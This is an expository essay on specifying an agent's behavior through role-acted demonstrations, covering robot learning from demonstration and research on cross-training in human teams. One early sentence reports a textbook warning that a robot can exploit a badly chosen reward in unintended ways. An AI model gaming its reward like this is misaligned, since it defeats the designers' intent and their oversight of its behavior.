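# Specifying another agent's behavior by acting out its role

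## What it means to specify behavior by acting out a role

A person places screws at an assembly bench and a robot drills them in. The person wants the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, but the robot waits until all the screws are placed. So they trade jobs for a round. The robot places the screws, the person drills each one straight away, and the robot records what the person did and when. When they switch back, the robot has an example of how a driller should behave at this bench. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, built a training procedure around this role swap, with the practice rounds in a simulator.

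The person's turn with the drill is a role-acted demonstration, in which a person performs another agent's part. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a car or a chatbot. When the same person places screws to show how they place screws, that is an own-role demonstration. Other role-acted demonstrations include teammates swapping positions to learn each other's work, researchers having people play the parties to a dispute to forecast its outcome, drivers showing a car how they want it to drive, and writers composing the replies an AI assistant should give. In each case, someone treats the performance as information about an agent who wasn't performing, so it matters how reliable that information is.

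### States, actions, policies and rewards

Roboticists describe a job like the driller's in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, which for the driller means which holes have a screw in them and which screws the robot has drilled. An action is what the agent does next, such as drilling the left screw or waiting. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, often written π(s) = a. A reward is a number for how good it is to take a given action in a given state. If a designer can write down the rewards, a computer can work out the policy that yields the largest total over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones.

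It is hard to write down a reward that captures the desired behavior. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways nobody wanted. It is often easier to show the robot what to do. Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is the family of methods that turn examples of a task into a policy. Its appeal, according to Lee (2017) in *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, is that people with no background in engineering or programming can teach a robot what they need at their own workplace.

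Behavior cloning is the simplest method in the family. An engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations and fits a policy to them, much as one would train a program to label photographs. Training usually minimizes the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, which makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible in the states where the demonstrator took them. The formula doesn't measure whether those actions were good. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acts optimally. Real collections of robot demonstrations fall short of that, and *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) points to large differences in quality between robot operators.

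The main alternative to behavior cloning, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the demonstrations to infer a reward and then computes a policy from it. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two methods using an example in which an expert shows a robot some fast routes across a city. Behavior cloning copies the turns, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning may infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies at any junction. However, the inferred reward is ambiguous, because many different rewards would lead to the same driving.

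Small errors also compound in behavior cloning. Each one moves the robot slightly away from the states in the demonstrations, where it has less data to guide it and makes more errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a cloned policy can therefore copy the recorded actions closely and still fail when it runs the task itself. Role-acting may make this problem worse, because somebody or something else has to place the screws while the person drills. If the stand-in places them in a different order than the person does, the robot will later face arrangements of screws that the demonstration never covered.

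### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose someone asks whether the person's turn with the drill was accurate. They could have any of three things in mind.

Predictive accuracy is the share of states in the demonstration in which the portrayed agent would have taken the same action. Measuring it requires an agent that already behaves in some particular way, such as a colleague who has drilled for years or a programmed robot.

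Preference accuracy is how closely the demonstration matches what the demonstrator wants the agent to do. Only the demonstrator can say what that is, so researchers have to ask. Eight of the 36 people in the drilling experiment changed their preference during training, so a preference score depends partly on when researchers ask.

Feasibility is whether the portrayed agent, with its own body, skills and information, can carry out what the person showed and succeed. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, measure part of this for a robot arm. They train a model of how the arm moves, give it a motion that a person made with a handheld gripper, and compare the model's next position with the person's. Each of six components (three of position, three of angle) gets a score of exp(−gap/σ), where σ sets how much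 a gap lowers the score. The average of the six ranges from near 0, for a motion the arm cannot follow, to 1. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) uses a similar score to give more weight to demonstrations that a learner with a different body could follow. Such scores are a better measure of whether the agent can carry out a motion than of whether it would succeed, because an arm could trace a person's motion perfectly and still strip a screw.

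An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A job has ten screws. After each screw goes in, the driller can drill at once or wait, which makes ten decision points. The worker, acting as the driller, drills at once all ten times. The robot's current program drills after every second screw. The worker actually wants the robot to drill at once except after screws 4 and 8, when the worker needs a moment to steady the plate with both hands. They forgot about this while holding the drill. Screws 8, 9 and 10 sit under a ledge that a person can reach around but the robot's arm cannot.

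| Screw | Worker shows | Robot's program | Worker wants | Robot can drill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drill | wait | drill | yes |
| 2 | drill | drill | drill | yes |
| 3 | drill | wait | drill | yes |
| 4 | drill | drill | wait | yes |
| 5 | drill | wait | drill | yes |
| 6 | drill | drill | drill | yes |
| 7 | drill | wait | drill | yes |
| 8 | drill | drill | wait | no |
| 9 | drill | wait | drill | no |
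| 10 | drill | drill | drill | no |

Predictive accuracy is 5 out of 10, preference accuracy is 8, and feasibility is 7. The demonstration passes on all three measures only at screws 2 and 6.

If an engineer now trains the robot to clone the demonstration, it tries to drill at once every time. Predictive accuracy rises to 10 out of 10, although the demonstration is the same as before. The worker still doesn't want drilling after screws 4 and 8, and the arm still can't get under the ledge. A perfect match after training is therefore evidence that the training worked, but not that the worker showed the right thing.

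The right measure therefore depends on whether the agent's behavior is already settled. Someone who plays a foreign negotiator to forecast the negotiator's next move cares about prediction, and what they would like the negotiator to do is irrelevant. Someone teaching a robot usually wants to replace its current behavior, so the preference score is the relevant measure, though feasibility limits how much of the demonstrated behavior the robot can carry out.

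Counting matches can also make the preference score too low. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that several action sequences may suit the same situation. If the worker doesn't care which side drilling starts from, a robot that starts on the right can differ at every step from a demonstration that starts on the left, even though no one has made a mistake. A fair preference score would count any action the worker would accept.

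### How a role-acted demonstration goes wrong

The worker in the example forgot something and had a better reach than the robot. There are other ways to mislead a learner, and most of them need no carelessness at all:

- The actor may not know the job, as when someone who places screws has never learned how hard to press a drill.
- The actor may know the job and still behave differently once in the role, for instance by working more slowly and deliberately than anyone would on an ordinary shift.
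- The actor may handle the controls badly, and the damage lasts: the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, found that robots kept about 90% of the extra distance that detours had added to their training examples.
- The actor may have another body, so that the robot cannot directly execute the actions it receives.
- The actor may know things the agent doesn't, and in *RAIL* (2026) learners that had failed to copy a better-informed teacher matched it or came close once they had equivalent information.

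These faults lower different scores. A worker who has never drilled is a poor guide to what an experienced driller does, but may know exactly when the drilling should happen because they have to wait for it. When the controls are clumsy, the worker knows what they want, but the recording doesn't show it. If the robot's body or knowledge differs from the worker's, the demonstration can fail even with a perfect preference score, because the robot can't make the movement or can't tell when to make it.

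### People's own jobs as the baseline

A 70% match between a role-acted demonstration and the agent's behavior is hard to judge without knowing how well people demonstrate their own jobs. Demonstrating their own job avoids much of the error from the sources listed above, because the performer knows the work, uses their own body and sees what they normally see. The remaining error comes from slips, ordinary variation between attempts, and the act of demonstrating. If the same person does worse when acting out another's role, the difference is roughly the error added by standing in for someone else.

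On simple jobs, people's demonstrations of their own role match what they actually do fairly well. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) compared the placements people demonstrated in a place-and-drill task with those they made when performing it. In most cases the two were identical, so the researchers had to simulate deviations to test how their robot would handle them. However, such a short task leaves little room for inconsistency.

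There is also good evidence that people act differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) starts from the idea that a good example rules out wrong guesses. For instance, 2, 18 and 202 illustrate "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2, which also fit "the number 2". In the paper's model of demonstrations, a person who is simply doing a task mostly picks efficient actions, and an observer who assumes this can use Bayes' rule to infer the person's probable goal from their path. A person who is showing the task favors paths that would lead this observer to the right goal. The probability of showing a path is proportional to P(goal | path)^α, and a larger α makes this preference stronger.

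Two experiments tested the model on people. In the first, 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Those whose bonus depended on a partner more often entered the goal from the side that distinguished it from its neighbors, on average 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others. In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered over several kinds of safe tile and revisited more squares (1.38 revisits on average, against 0.10) but won about as many points.

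Whether the loops count as errors again depends on the standard used to judge them. They are a bad record of how the person would cross the grid when not trying to teach, but they help a learner infer the rewards. When the researchers gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better from the paths meant to teach. Behavior cloning would presumably do worse with those paths, since a cloned policy would repeat the loops.

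People will change what they choose as well as how they move. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Those told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, which cost them money. In a second experiment, people did the same even when they would never meet the AI themselves. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI before kept to their changed behavior.

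These participants were responding to offers, not demonstrating how to make them, so the parallel with the drill is loose. Still, a developer would have been wrong to treat their answers as a sample of ordinary behavior, and might have been closer to the truth in treating them as a sign of how people want an AI to divide money. Even when people act in their own role, they can show what they want more accurately than what they ordinarily do.

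This complicates the baseline, because if a worker places screws on an ordinary shift and later takes the drill "to show the robot how", any difference in accuracy could come from the change of job, the change from working to demonstrating, or both. A fair comparison would have the same person demonstrate both jobs, with the same instructions about who will learn from the demonstrations.

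## Human teams whose members trade positions

Human teams seem a good place to look for that comparison because teammates have similar bodies and can sit at each other's controls. Trainers have had teammates swap jobs since at least the early 1990s, a practice they call cross-training. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the definition from Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), which covers any instruction that prepares each team member for the others' duties.

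Cross-training comes in three forms. In positional clarification, someone explains a teammate's job, usually in a talk or a discussion. Positional modeling lets members watch someone do the job, and positional rotation has them do it themselves. On a ship's radar team, for example, one person might track aircraft while another identifies them. The identifier could hear a talk about tracking, watch the tracker follow an aircraft across the screen, or take the tracker's seat and follow one.

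Only rotation involves a role-acted demonstration. In modeling, members usually watch an own-role demonstration, since the obvious person to watch is the one who normally does the job.

The drilling robot was supposed to learn by watching the worker use the drill, but trainers designed rotation to benefit the person performing the role. An identifier who takes the tracker's seat is supposed to learn by doing. The tracker might also learn something, such as how early the identifier would like to hear about a new aircraft.

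### How trading jobs is supposed to help

The theory behind cross-training is based on mental models, the internal pictures of how things work that people use to predict what will happen next. The tracker has one of the radar and another of the task. Cross-training mainly targets the team-interaction model, which covers who does what, who depends on whom and what information has to pass between them. Teammates with similar models can guess what the others are about to do or need. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas argue in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that this is how a team keeps track of a fast-changing situation together.

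Suppose the identifier spends a session tracking and learns that a new aircraft takes ten seconds to show up clearly. Such knowledge of a teammate's job is called interpositional knowledge. Back in their own seat, the identifier stops asking for a position during those ten seconds. The tracker makes fewer mistakes because nobody interrupts, and the team identifies more aircraft. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* similarly argues for cross-training in medicine on the grounds that people who have taken on a colleague's role should be better able to monitor and anticipate what that colleague does.

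A team with time to spare can get by without this, because the identifier can just ask whether the track is ready. So the theory predicts that cross-training helps most when people are too busy to talk.

Volpe and colleagues tested this prediction with 80 male undergraduates, who worked in pairs at a flight simulator. Some pairs received cross-training and others didn't, and each group included pairs with heavy and light workloads. The cross-trained pairs showed better teamwork and communication and performed the task better. The researchers had also predicted that cross-training would help more under a heavy workload, but they didn't find this.

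Two years later, some of the same researchers tested positional rotation with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998, *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*). Members of the cross-trained teams learned more about each other's jobs than members of the other teams, but cross-training improved performance only when the workload was high. The researchers suggest that it lets teams coordinate without having to say what they need. They also thought the best form of cross-training might depend on the task, and recommended rotation when members rely heavily on each other.

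The second experiment's result fits the theory, but the first's doesn't, and a later test of a related variable also went against the prediction. Sabella's (2000) doctoral dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, compared simpler and more complex environments and found that cross-training helped about as much in both. Complexity isn't quite the same as workload, because a task can be complicated and still leave time for conversation. Still, the evidence that cross-training helps only under pressure is fairly thin.

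### Testing the steps in between

Higher scores in cross-trained teams don't show that shared mental models caused the improvement, since those teams might simply be more motivated or know each other better. Marks, Sabella and colleagues therefore measured the steps between training and performance in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (2002). They ran two experiments using computer simulations, with 45 teams in the first and 49 in the second. In both, cross-training made members' team-interaction models more alike, and coordination mediated the relationship between shared models and performance.

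To say that coordination "mediated" the relationship between shared models and performance means that the part of the relationship that runs through coordination is distinguishable from zero. That part is the product *a* × *b*, where *a* is the increase in coordination that goes with a one-unit increase in how far members share a model, and *b* is the increase in performance that goes with a one-unit increase in coordination among teams that share their models to the same degree.

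This supports the theory better than a simple difference in scores would, and finding it twice strengthens that support. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experimenters controlled the training but not how well each team coordinated. Three quick learners would probably form similar models, coordinate smoothly and score well, even if none of these caused the others.

Sabella's dissertation and the first experiment in the 2002 article almost certainly used the same teams. For the dissertation, Sabella studied 135 psychology undergraduates in 45 three-person teams, who flew missions on a helicopter simulator. The article's first experiment also had 45 teams, and Sabella is the article's second author. If so, the dissertation and the article together cover 94 teams, not the 139 that result from counting the 45 teams twice.

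### Accurate models and similar models

The dissertation is still worth reading separately because Sabella asked whether it helps a team to have similar mental models, which closely match each other, or accurate ones, which closely match a correct account of the task and the team.

An invented example shows how these can differ. In a three-person team, each member could send information to either of the other two, which makes six possible links. Each member marks every link as essential or unnecessary, and an expert supplies the right answers.

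In one team, all three members make the same three mistakes about six links, so their similarity is 100% but their accuracy is only 50%. One of their mistakes is to mark a report that the pilot needs as unnecessary, so nobody sends it or notices that it's missing. In another team, each member makes one mistake, each about a different link. Every member is right about five of the six links, so accuracy is 83%. Any two members disagree about two links, which lowers similarity to 67%, but most people would still prefer to fly with this team.

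Sabella found that cross-training improved both accuracy and similarity. Of the two, only accuracy predicted how well teams coordinated. Neither predicted how much or how well members backed each other up. Backup and good coordination were both associated with better overall performance.

Sabella's result is hard to reconcile with the article, at least for the first experiment. If similar models don't predict coordination, coordination can't connect them to performance. The article and the dissertation may have scored "shared" models differently or analyzed the same data differently. The second experiment, with 49 teams, provides separate evidence that sharing matters, so Sabella's result doesn't rule out the idea.

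Accuracy and agreement are also hard to separate for a mathematical reason. If two people each get at most a share *e* of the links wrong, they can disagree about at most 2*e* of them. So people who are nearly always right must nearly always agree, though people who agree can both be wrong. Training that teaches a job correctly will tend to raise both scores, and with a few dozen teams it's difficult to tell which one improved performance.

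Accuracy seems a safer target than similarity for anyone using a job swap to specify behavior. If an identifier shows a tracker a wrong way to track and the tracker accepts it, their models become more similar but the team is worse off.

### How much of the job people need to learn

Rotation takes time and a spare seat at the equipment, so trainers would like to know whether explaining teammates' jobs would be enough. Marks and colleagues ran two experiments, which gave inconsistent results on how deep cross-training must be to improve shared models. Sabella used only clarification and modeling, and members' models became more accurate and more similar without anyone performing a teammate's job.

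Other work also suggests that people can learn a lot about a role without performing it. In 1995, Duncan and colleagues tested a desktop trainer for the US Navy. It played simulated conversations between team members alongside visual scenarios to teach trainees how the roles in a team fit together. The Navy personnel who took part learned more about their teammates' roles, and team performance improved.

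Trainers seem able to cut the content only so far. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2000) tested a shorter "conceptual" version that covered how members work together instead of the full content of each job. They compared it with full cross-training and two control conditions, using three-person teams that each flew two simulated helicopter missions. The results only weakly supported full cross-training, though it increased members' knowledge of each other's jobs. The conceptual version had little effect, according to *cross training*, an annotated reading list from UC San Diego.

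These results suggest that people need to learn something about the tasks a teammate carries out, and that a general account of who works with whom isn't enough. The evidence that they have to perform those tasks themselves is much weaker. Better teamwork after a rotation doesn't show that people acted out the role well, because it could come from what they saw and heard during the session.

### What happens when people really have to switch

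Rotation also uses up practice time. An experiment published in 2000 measured this effect in a simulated naval surveillance task and came closer than the others to testing how well people do a teammate's job.

Each team had three positions and went through three training sessions, followed by three exercise sessions under time pressure. In one group of teams, every member spent a full training session in each position. The other two groups had no cross-training. At the first exercise session, the experimenters unexpectedly moved every member of the cross-trained teams, and of one group without cross-training, into a teammate's position. The last group kept its original positions as a control.

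The groups therefore began the exercise with different amounts of practice in the jobs they now had to do:

| Group | Earlier sessions in the job they now held | Result in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-trained, then moved | 1 | No significant immediate drop, but below the control teams |
| Moved without cross-training | 0 | Significant immediate drop |
| Neither | 3 | The level that cross-trained teams failed to reach |

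One session in a teammate's seat was apparently enough to prevent a sudden fall in performance. But the control teams, which had no cross-training, had improved faster during training, and the cross-trained teams never caught up with them. The researchers described this as a choice about how to use a fixed amount of training time. A crew that may lose a member without warning might accept a lower score so that it can rearrange itself. If a crew always works in the same positions, it would do better to practice those.

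The experimenters moved all of the cross-trained teams, so there was no unmoved cross-trained group to compare them with. The gap between these teams and the controls could therefore come from less practice in each job, the surprise of the move, or both. Less practice is the more likely explanation, because the move had no significant immediate effect on the cross-trained teams, and they were already improving more slowly before it.

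### Disrupting practice instead

The most direct challenge to cross-training came from Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*. They doubted that building shared knowledge was the best way to prepare a team for surprises. Their alternative, perturbation training, disrupts coordination while the team is still learning the task. For example, an instructor might cut the radio link between two people so that they have to pass messages through a third. Everyone keeps their own job, but the team has to find new ways of working together.

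The researchers divided 26 teams among perturbation training, cross-training and procedural training, in which a team practices a standard way of doing the task. Each team flew nine missions with a simulated drone, three of which tested how well it adapted to something new. The researchers measured team performance, how quickly teams responded to new events and how much knowledge members shared.

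Cross-training significantly increased members' shared knowledge of teamwork, as the theory predicts. But the perturbation-trained teams significantly outperformed the others on two of the three test missions. Cross-trained teams had the highest average on the other mission, and the procedurally trained teams adapted worst.

The cross-trained teams did not do best overall, which suggests that shared knowledge is not the main thing that makes teams adaptable. Gorman and colleagues argue that practice should contain as much variation in coordination as the team will face later. Having to reroute messages during training, for example, gives a team practice at rerouting even if its members can't describe each other's jobs.

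These results call for some caution because the study had only 26 teams, with eight or nine for each kind of training. The test missions required teams to cope with novelty, which perturbation training rehearses, so the results are weaker evidence about routine work or replacing a missing colleague. The cross-trained teams were also more adaptable than the procedurally trained ones. The National Academies committee concluded from the wider literature that cross-training generally benefits teams, that perturbation training can be even better, and that no single method suits every team.

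Studies also disagree about whether teams do better when they have worked together longer. Espevik, Johnsen and Eid (2011), in *Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training*, compared 11 established teams of Norwegian naval cadets with 12 newly formed ones. The established teams, whose members already knew each other's characteristics, performed better on the same naval scenarios. But *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) found that mixed teams, which had no long history together, were more adaptive. Familiarity may help a team do what it already knows how to do but make it slower to try something else. That would fit both results, though the tasks and teams also differed in many other ways.

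### How well people play a teammate's part

None of these experiments provides the comparison the previous section called for. The researchers scored how well teams performed, how they coordinated and what members knew, but not how closely someone who took a teammate's position behaved like that teammate.

A simple experiment could measure how well one teammate predicts another's decisions. The experimenter could pause the radar simulation at 50 moments and ask the identifier, sitting in the tracker's seat, what to do next. The usual tracker would answer the same 50 questions, then answer them again a week later. If the tracker's two sets of answers matched 45 times and the identifier matched the tracker's first set 36 times, the identifier's predictive accuracy would be 72%, against a baseline of 90%. The 18-point gap would be a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost when someone else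 plays the part.

The naval surveillance experiment provides partial evidence, because it recorded how teams performed when people took over each other's positions. But a team score can't show whether the new tracker worked the way the old one did, since the two might identify the same number of aircraft using completely different methods. A drop in the score is also weak evidence about fidelity, because it could come from one person's clumsiness in a new seat or from three people all having to adjust at once. The cadet experiment has a similar limitation, because its researchers measured performance during cross-training itself but only for whole teams.

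In medicine, some researchers have observed people in swapped roles. Hedges, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams' Teamwork and Collaboration*, put 24 trainees into pairs of one doctor and one pharmacist. In half of the pairs, the doctor learned to calculate a drug dose and the pharmacist learned to insert a breathing tube, and they then practiced these tasks on a simulated patient. The other pairs practiced their own professions' tasks.

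The cross-trained participants' ratings of their own teamwork rose from 42.8 to 46.1 out of 54, and those of the other participants rose from 44.1 to 45.8. Only the first increase was statistically significant. But the researchers compared each group with its own earlier ratings rather than with the other group, so the result is weak evidence that swapping roles caused the improvement.

During the practice, the pharmacists needed the doctors' help to position the instrument that exposes the vocal cords, and the doctors checked with the pharmacists about which laboratory values to put into the dosing formula. The person who normally did each job ended up coaching the person playing it. That is probably good for teamwork, but it makes it hard to treat the performance as a demonstration of the role, since the correct parts may have come from the coach.

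The closest thing to an observation of how faithfully people play a colleague's role comes from an intensive care unit in Denmark. Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Authentic roles matter*, studied hospital simulations and interviewed 16 doctors and nurses about them. They report that participants in cross-training often stereotype or caricature their colleagues' roles, and their field notes describe some acting comically when playing another profession. Most interviewees preferred to train in their own roles. Less experienced staff in particular found cross-training uncomfortable, while some of the more experienced clinicians thought it helped them reflect on how they worked.

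This is a different problem from lack of skill. A doctor who works with nurses every day may know well what a nurse would do next and still play the part for laughs. An observer who took the performance as accurate would learn more about the doctor's embarrassment or the hospital's running jokes than about nursing. The evidence is limited because it comes from one unit, and nobody counted the caricatures or compared them with what nurses actually did. Krarup also led the simulation program and worked as a senior doctor in the department, which may have affected what people were willing to say.

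## How well team members know their own job and a teammate's

A doctor who plays a nurse for laughs may still know exactly what a nurse would do, and that knowledge is easier to measure than the acting. The psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues spent years measuring this kind of knowledge in teams that flew a simulated drone. They scored what people knew about their own job (positional knowledge) separately from what they knew about their teammates' jobs (interpositional knowledge).

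A role-acted demonstration is likely to be flawed if people know a teammate's job much less well than their own, even if they are skilled with the controls. If they know both jobs about equally well, errors in the demonstration must have another source, such as difficulty with the controls or poor acting.

### How to score knowledge of a job

*The Role of Individual and Team Cognition in Uninhabited Air Vehicle Command-and-Control* (Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues, 2004) describes the drone task. A pilot sets the drone's speed, heading and altitude, a camera operator photographs targets, and a planner works out the route. They train for about an hour and a half, then fly 40-minute missions as a team.

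To find out what team members know, the researchers have each member rate how related eleven terms from the task, such as altitude, zoom and fuel, are to one another. The member rates all 55 pairs on a six-point scale. A program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network of linked terms. With the settings the researchers chose, it keeps the direct link between two terms unless a path through other terms connects them and every link on that path has a higher rating.

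The researchers then compare the network with a reference network for each job. They built the references from the ratings of people and teams who had scored highest in earlier experiments, rather than from a manual.

An invented example with four terms and two jobs shows the arithmetic. A pilot rates the six possible pairs:

| Pair | Pilot's rating | Link in pilot's network | Link in pilot reference | Link in camera reference |
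|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and airspeed | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| Altitude and zoom | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Altitude and shutter speed | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Zoom and shutter speed | 3 | no | no | yes |
| Airspeed and shutter speed | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Airspeed and zoom | 1 | no | no | no |

Pathfinder drops the link between zoom and shutter speed, for instance, because that link is rated 3 and the path through altitude has links rated 5 and 4. The pilot's network then has three links. Two of them also appear in the pilot reference, and the two networks have four distinct links in total, so the pilot's positional score is 2/4, or 0.50. Only one of the pilot's links appears in the camera reference, and those two networks have five distinct links in total, so the interpositional score is 1/5, or 0.20. In the real three-person teams, the interpositional score is the average for the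 two teammates' jobs.

This pilot may score higher on the pilot reference because the camera reference is harder to match, and not because they know flying better than photography. Suppose pilots average 0.60 on the pilot reference, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.15 on the camera reference, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then this pilot is one standard deviation below average on their own job and one above on the camera operator's. Cooke's group standardized the scores in this way before averaging them for each team. These team averages show whether a team knows more about a job than other teams do, but not whether its members know their own jobs better than each other's.

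A second test does allow a rough comparison. It covers what the researchers call teamwork knowledge, meaning who has to tell whom what, whereas the ratings cover taskwork knowledge. Each member reads a scenario and ticks which of 16 messages the team absolutely needs. The pilot's positional score covers the 11 messages that go to or from the pilot, and the interpositional score covers the other five, which pass between the camera operator and the planner.

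### The gap between the two scores

Cooke and colleagues ran this test in two experiments with 20 teams each. In half of the teams all three members sat in one room, and in the others they were separated. The average scores, as percentages of the available points, were close:

| When the team took the test | Seating | Own job | Teammates' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before any mission | One room | 72% | 70% |
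| Experiment 1, before any mission | Separated | 72% | 71% |
| Experiment 1, after seven missions | One room | 77% | 77% |
| Experiment 1, after seven missions | Separated | 79% | 74% |
| Experiment 2, after three missions | One room | 56% | 54% |
| Experiment 2, after three missions | Separated | 56% | 50% |

People always did at least as well on their own job as on a teammate's, but the gap was never more than six points, and in one case it was zero. Teams within the same group typically differed by more than that.

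These are probably the most direct figures on how well members of a working team know their own role and a partner's, and they are encouraging for anyone who wants people to act out a colleague's part. But the scoring makes them hard to trust. A member earns two points for ticking a message the team always needs, and two for leaving blank a message it doesn't always need. A blank sheet therefore gets full marks on every message that isn't always needed. If four of the pilot's own 11 messages were always needed, and one of the other five was, a blank sheet would score 64% on the pilot's job and 80% on the teammates'. A gap of a few points between the two scores could come entirely from the share of messages in each set that are always needed.

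The scores reported for the second experiment are inconsistent. The questionnaire consists entirely of own-job and teammates' messages, so the overall score should fall between the scores on those two parts. But teams earned about 72% of the points overall and only 50% to 56% on each part. The first experiment's figures don't have this problem. Either the researchers scored the parts differently the second time or there is a mistake in the tables. I would therefore be wary of reading the fall from the high seventies in the first experiment to the fifties in the second as a loss of knowledge.

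### What people learn while flying together

Between the first and last missions of Experiment 1, questionnaire scores rose for both members' own jobs and their teammates' jobs. In the ratings of task concepts, only knowledge of teammates' jobs increased significantly. Cooke and Myers (2009) found the same pattern in *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield*, where some teams communicated by voice and others by text. They attributed the increase to members talking and learning about each other's roles.

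Averaged over both seating arrangements in the 2004 experiment, members' scores on their own jobs rose by 0.27 standardized units and their scores on teammates' jobs by 0.30, which is practically the same. Only the second change was significant, because the first was less consistent across teams, and this difference in significance doesn't show that the changes themselves differ. A larger gain on teammates' jobs would make sense, since members had already learned their own jobs in training and had more left to learn about the others.

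Seating seems to have mattered more. Teams in one room improved their interpositional score by 0.52, compared with 0.08 for separated teams. In the second experiment, teams in one room had higher taskwork scores for both kinds of job. Nobody in these teams traded seats, so people can apparently learn a fair amount about a colleague's work by being near them.

Trading jobs teaches more than standard training does, though. Cooke, Salas and Kiekel (2003), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, compared cross-training methods in 36 teams. Teams with full cross-training gained more taskwork and teamwork knowledge than control teams or teams given a shortened "conceptual" version. Cooke's group later suggested that people need to understand the tasks before they can benefit from lessons about teamwork. For example, someone who doesn't know how altitude affects a photograph gains little from learning that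 the pilot must tell the camera operator the altitude.

### Whether knowledge goes with performance

If interpositional knowledge makes teams work well, teams with more of it should score higher, and in some studies they do. In *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge*, high-performing teams knew more about the task from their teammates' perspective than low-performing teams did. In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, both taskwork and teamwork knowledge of other jobs correlated with performance.

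The drone experiments give much weaker support. Across four of them, Cooke and colleagues found that taskwork knowledge correlated with team performance in only one test session of the first experiment, which had 11 teams. In that session, every taskwork measure except knowledge of one's own job was related to performance. Cooke and Myers found a correlation of −0.32 between taskwork knowledge of teammates' jobs and later performance, and 0.01 for the teamwork equivalent. Neither correlation was significant.

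In one of the four experiments, the researchers also let members of ten teams discuss the task and look at each other's screens, but not members of the other eight. The teams that could share learned more about the whole task but performed no better. This counts against the theory more than a missing correlation does, because the researchers controlled which teams could share.

However, noise in the tests could hide a real relationship. In the 2009 experiment, teams' taskwork scores for teammates' jobs correlated only 0.18 between the first and second sessions. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If 0.18 is the reliability of the knowledge score and performance is measured perfectly, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.18, or about 0.21. With the 17 teams in that analysis, a correlation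 has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. Some of the instability may be real learning between sessions, but results from such an unstable test are only weak evidence against a relationship.

Fatigue and boredom probably made it worse. In the first 2004 experiment, members took one test before flying a mission and the other just before going home, and the researchers watched them rush through the questions.

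### From knowing a job to doing it

A role-acted demonstration depends on whether a person who knows a job can also perform it. The drone simulator scores each role separately, subtracting penalties from a starting score of 1,000 points. A pilot loses points for straying off course, a camera operator for bad or duplicate photographs, and a planner for routing errors.

Cooke and colleagues compared these scores with taskwork knowledge in 69 teams (207 people). Knowing more about the task didn't predict better performance in any of the three roles. But they used each person's knowledge score for the whole task rather than for their own job, so a narrower test might have found a relationship.

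Five teams with relevant experience were also invited to fly the drone. On the message questionnaire, ordinary teams averaged 24.8 out of 32 in the first main experiment and 23.2 in the second.

| Team | Average questionnaire score | Clearly outperformed ordinary teams |
|---|---|---|
| Flight students | 26.7 | yes |
| The simulator's own experimenters | 26.3 | yes |
| Drone designers | 24.3 | no |
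| Video game players | 22.0 | yes |
| Flight instructors | 18.0 | no |

The video game players were among the best performers, yet they scored below the ordinary teams on the questionnaire and unusually low on taskwork knowledge of their own jobs. They had a long history of playing networked games together, and the researchers thought they did well because of this practice in coordinating. If an engineer had asked them how to fly the drone, their explanation might have been poor, and a recording of them flying it would have been much more useful.

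The drone designers had the opposite difficulty, which shows that someone with real expertise in a role can still act it out incorrectly. Two of them had operated real drones, and the simulator looked familiar but worked differently enough that their experience got in the way.

Five teams are too few to establish a general rule, and the experimenters had the advantage of knowing the test. But the mismatch isn't surprising given what the tests measure. A pilot may know that altitude and zoom are closely related without knowing whether to climb or descend at a given moment. A network of concepts doesn't assign an action to any state, so it isn't a policy in the sense used earlier.

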